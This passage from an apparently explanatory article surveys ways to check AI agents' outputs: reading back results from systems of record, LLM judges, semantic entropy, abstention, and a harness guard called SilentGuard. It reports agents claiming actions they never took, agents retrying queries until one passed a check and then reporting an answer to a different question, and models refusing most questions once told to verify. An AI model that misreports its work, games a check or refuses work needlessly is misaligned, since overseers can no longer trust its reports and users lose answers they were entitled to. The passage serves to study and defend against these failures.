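Adding the list takes one line per filter, but the service's publisher, or whoever adapts the service for agents, has to write it and keep it complete. One car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although the filter also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" all 23 times and got plausible but wrong results. The agent tests covered only three vendors. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach these services.

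#### Confirming results in the system of record

When an agent claims to have done something, the harness can check the claim against the system of record, the database that an organisation treats as authoritative. For a flight booking, that is the airline's reservation system.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much such evidence helps an LLM judge. The study copied correct runs by agents working on a test server with the de-identified records of real patients, and planted one error in each copy, producing 416 flawed runs. In some, the agent reported an order it had never placed, and in others it skipped a laboratory check it should have made before ordering a drug. Six open models judged the flawed and correct runs separately.

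The middle columns below give the share of flawed runs the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs they flagged. A score of 0 means the judges couldn't tell the two apart, and 1 is perfect.

| What the judge could read | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
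| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges did much better when they saw the record system's responses, but seeing the agent's own reasoning made them worse at catching errors that changed the answer. A company that pays for an LLM judge should therefore give it the raw tool responses and probably leave out the agent's explanations.

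Ghafouri also combined the judges with an ordinary program that checked each run against the full patient record, and together they detected 97% of the planted errors. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the program tested for the same kinds of error that the study planted, such as the wrong patient, the wrong dose or a missing order. The study also used only correct runs that had passed the program's checks, so it didn't measure how often the program raises false alarms.

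The test server acknowledged orders without saving them, so Ghafouri couldn't test the most direct check, reading the order back after the agent places it. That check requires one extra query per action, and someone has to specify what the database should contain. It confirms only that the action happened. In the headphones example, the payment system could show that a refund had gone through, but not that the customer was entitled to one.

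#### Asking the same question several times

Many questions have no count to cross-check and no record to consult. A developer can then fall back on the repeated-question check described earlier, often called self-consistency, which needs no access to the model's internals. Semantic entropy is a more refined version. It groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread across groups:

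$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If 15 answers all mean the same thing, $H = 0$. If they split evenly into three groups of five, $H = \log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested this on 706 questions about medical images. They asked each question 15 times and withheld the answer if $H$ exceeded 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 it still answered. From these figures, the filter withheld about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and let 79 wrong answers through. For one of those 79, GPT-4o named the same wrong type of scan every time, so the entropy was zero.

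In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeats every time from errors that vary. Semantic entropy distinguished varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On repeated errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is near or below chance. It can fall below chance because a model's answers don't vary when it repeats an error, but sometimes do when it is right. As models got larger, varying errors became much less common, but repeated errors did not.

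In retrieval systems, errors often repeat because the model gets the same misleading passages each time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* gives the example of a question about which pharaoh an Egyptian temple honours. The right answer is Seti I, but the search kept returning material about Ramesses II, who is associated with the temple next door, and the model answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five.

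A similar thing happens within long answers, where one false statement may lead naturally to the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false statements that directly followed another one, although these were nearly four times as common as the ones that started a run. The comparison used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

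Disagreement between repeated attempts is still useful. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a confidence score from a working product that answers questions about databases. The score combined many checks, but nearly all its useful information came from whether five attempts agreed. On a second set of questions, a simpler score based mainly on agreement reduced the share of right answers withheld from 49.0% to 8.8%. The answers it passed without a warning were right 95.7% of the time, only slightly more often than all answers (92.6%).

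Agreement between repeated attempts can't correct a misunderstanding they all share. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The true answer is 213, but a reasonable query that counts the rows naming the state in the location column returns 2, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

Asking a different model can help. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B did so too on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector, but it needs labelled training examples and access to both models' internal activity. A second model won't help if it reads the same outdated price list as the first.

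### Permission to abstain

Evidence often changes an agent's stated confidence without changing its answer. In tests by Dip and colleagues, a warning lowered the agents' average stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents still reported the suspect number, as we would expect if their training had rewarded guessing.

Telling the agent that it could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. With this instruction, the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models, so a developer would have to test the instruction again after switching models.

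Agents can also abstain too much. When Dip and colleagues told three frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But when the service was working properly, the share of right answers dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models seem to have refused most questions instead of doing the check.

*I Don't Know* (2026) found a similar drawback in retrieval systems that assess their own certainty. When a GPT-based system had relevant passages, adding a self-assessment step reduced its confident answers from 22 of 30 questions to 12. With incomplete passages, confident answers fell from 19 to 6. In 720 runs, the extra step made some answers more cautious but never led the system to a different answer.

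### Enforcement outside the model

SilentGuard enforces its check in the harness instead of leaving the decision to the agent. If a count fails the check, the harness repeats the request once. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number from the response and tells the agent to try a different query or say that the count can't be determined. The harness also rejects any final answer with an unchecked count. After two rejections, it answers "cannot be determined" on the agent's behalf.

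With this rule, no open model gave wrong answers in more than 4% of faulty runs, and accuracy stayed at 84.9% when the service was working. On the three frontier models, wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. Stronger models also fail without protection. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of unprotected faulty runs, more than any open model.

Removing the suspect count matters, because in a version that rejected unchecked answers but left the count visible, the open models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of faulty runs. The agents often tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

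SilentGuard makes no extra model calls, but the additional queries and turns take time. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds on average instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as many tokens. An LLM judge took 47.2 seconds.

#### What SilentGuard can't do

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving none. In the faulty runs, it ended 95.8% of the time without a count, and the share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. (Some faults happen to leave the count correct.)

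It also misses any fault that leaves the sum unchanged. A service might match only the beginning of a word, so that a search for "lung" also counts "lungfish". If it makes the same mistake in the "and not" query, the two counts still add up. After finishing the system, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault, and on these it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The counts can also fail to add up for a service that works properly, if some records have no value for condition B.

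The researchers tried having the harness calculate the right count by another method. This worked well for the faults they had planned for, but on the new faults, 49 of the repaired counts were wrong and labeled as verified.

The researchers tested agents on nine real research databases, giving them documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement came from a simpler check, which compares the names in a request with the service's published list. Used alone, it left 21.0% of answers wrong. It also reports the invalid name to the agent, which can then fix it. Many of the remaining errors came from databases that take filters as part of a line of search text, where this check can't find them.

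Sending every request twice is even simpler, and it works better than SilentGuard when a fault clears after one or two attempts. It made almost no difference on real databases that ignored a filter every time. In tests with bookings, payments and messages, it also repeated these actions more than twice per run.

#### Answer rate and error rate

A system that refuses every question makes no errors, so its error rate means little without its answer rate. Dip and colleagues calculated both for a service that is faulty a quarter of the time. SilentGuard answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong. Without protection, agents answered 90%, and 24.6% of their answers were wrong. For 1,000 tasks, that gives:

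| Protection | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 679 | 221 | 100 |
| Advice from an LLM judge with the check's results | 692 | 218 | 90 |
| SilentGuard | 648 | 22 | 330 |

SilentGuard gives up about 31 right answers and avoids about 199 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with the value of a right one. The break-even point is

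$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{right answers lost}}{\text{wrong answers avoided}}$$

For SilentGuard in this example, $\lambda^* = 31/199 \approx 0.16$. Withholding pays off if a wrong answer does at least 16% as much harm as a right answer does good. The same calculation works for other methods:

| Method and test | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|
| SilentGuard, counts, service faulty a quarter of the time | 0.16 |
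| Semantic entropy, GPT-4o on medical images | 0.42 |
| SilentGuard, lists of records, new kinds of fault | 1.9 |
| Accepting an answer only if three checks agree, retrieval systems | 2.1 |

The last row comes from *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*. Its rule accepts an answer only if repeated attempts agree, the passages support the answer and the search looks sound. Accepted answers were right 91.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for all answers, but the rule accepted only 7.7% of all answers. It could suit a system that passes the rest to a human, but it rejects too many answers to be useful in a chatbot.

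These ratios come from very different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also depend on how often the service fails. When failures are rare, a guard prevents few errors, and false alarms account for more of its downside.

### Planting errors to test the checks

A check that has stopped working looks the same as one that has nothing to report, which is how the 67 empty checks in Wu's personal assistant went unnoticed. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm.

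*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) did the same with a set of tests for computer code. The researchers wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, and the tests caught fifteen. The other program rearranged the user's own list instead of leaving it unchanged, which the tests missed because their sample list was already in order. The exercise also exposed a gap in the tests' coverage of error handling, which the researchers then fixed.

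Planting errors can also help estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, which was missing from the earlier calculation about clean samples. If a hospital plants 20 serious errors in copies of old notes and its reviewers find 6, their estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they find 60 out of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. The hospital has to keep the altered copies out of patients' real records.

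A fair test also needs items without errors, because a check can catch more errors just by flagging more items. In Chen and colleagues' tests with word lists, the largest model found 37.5% of planted omissions and the smallest found 10.0%. But the largest also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per complete list. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested omissions planted in written reasoning, a better prompt raised detection from 31% to 79% while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. Another prompt reached 90% but also flagged half of the flawless reasoning.

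Good results on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. Fox and colleagues scored one judge on false statements they had planted in clinical notes and on errors prepared by physicians. Its paired score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.94 on the planted statements and 0.83 on the physicians' errors. People can also plant only the kinds of error they think of, so a test like this is weak evidence about failures that nobody expected.

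### Matching the check to the failure

The table includes measures from earlier sections, such as checking a note fact by fact, recording when documents expire, and using word-based detectors to pick out suspicious runs.

| Failure | Check that can reveal it | Cost and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A service ignores part of a request | Count check, or comparing filter names with the published list | Extra queries and about twice the time in faulty runs. The count check mostly leads to abstention and misses faults that keep the sum intact. |
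| An agent uses a value that the service doesn't recognise | A machine-readable list of allowed values | One line per filter, which the publisher must keep complete |
| An agent reports an action that never happened | Reading the result back from the system of record, or a word-based detector to choose runs for review | One query per action and a definition of the expected result. The detector needs labelled examples, and half its alarms were false in one test. |
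| A guess that changes from one attempt to the next | Semantic entropy | 15 answers per question in the radiology test, and some right answers withheld |
| A wrong answer that the model repeats every time | A different model or an independent source | A second system to run, which won't help if both read the same bad material |
| A statement that the source doesn't support | Groundedness check | Model calls for each statement. It passes omissions and outdated sources. |
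| An outdated document | Recorded end dates and links between versions | Someone has to maintain them |
| A fact missing from a clinical note | Fact-by-fact check | $0.05 to $0.45 per note. It missed 63% to 75% of flawed notes in the main test. |
| A contract clause that the search step missed | Asking about each type of clause with the full contract in view | Much more text to process, and models still miss some clauses |
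| A check or reviewer that no longer catches errors | Planted errors, mixed with items that have none | Staff time to create and review them. It covers only errors that someone thought to plant. |
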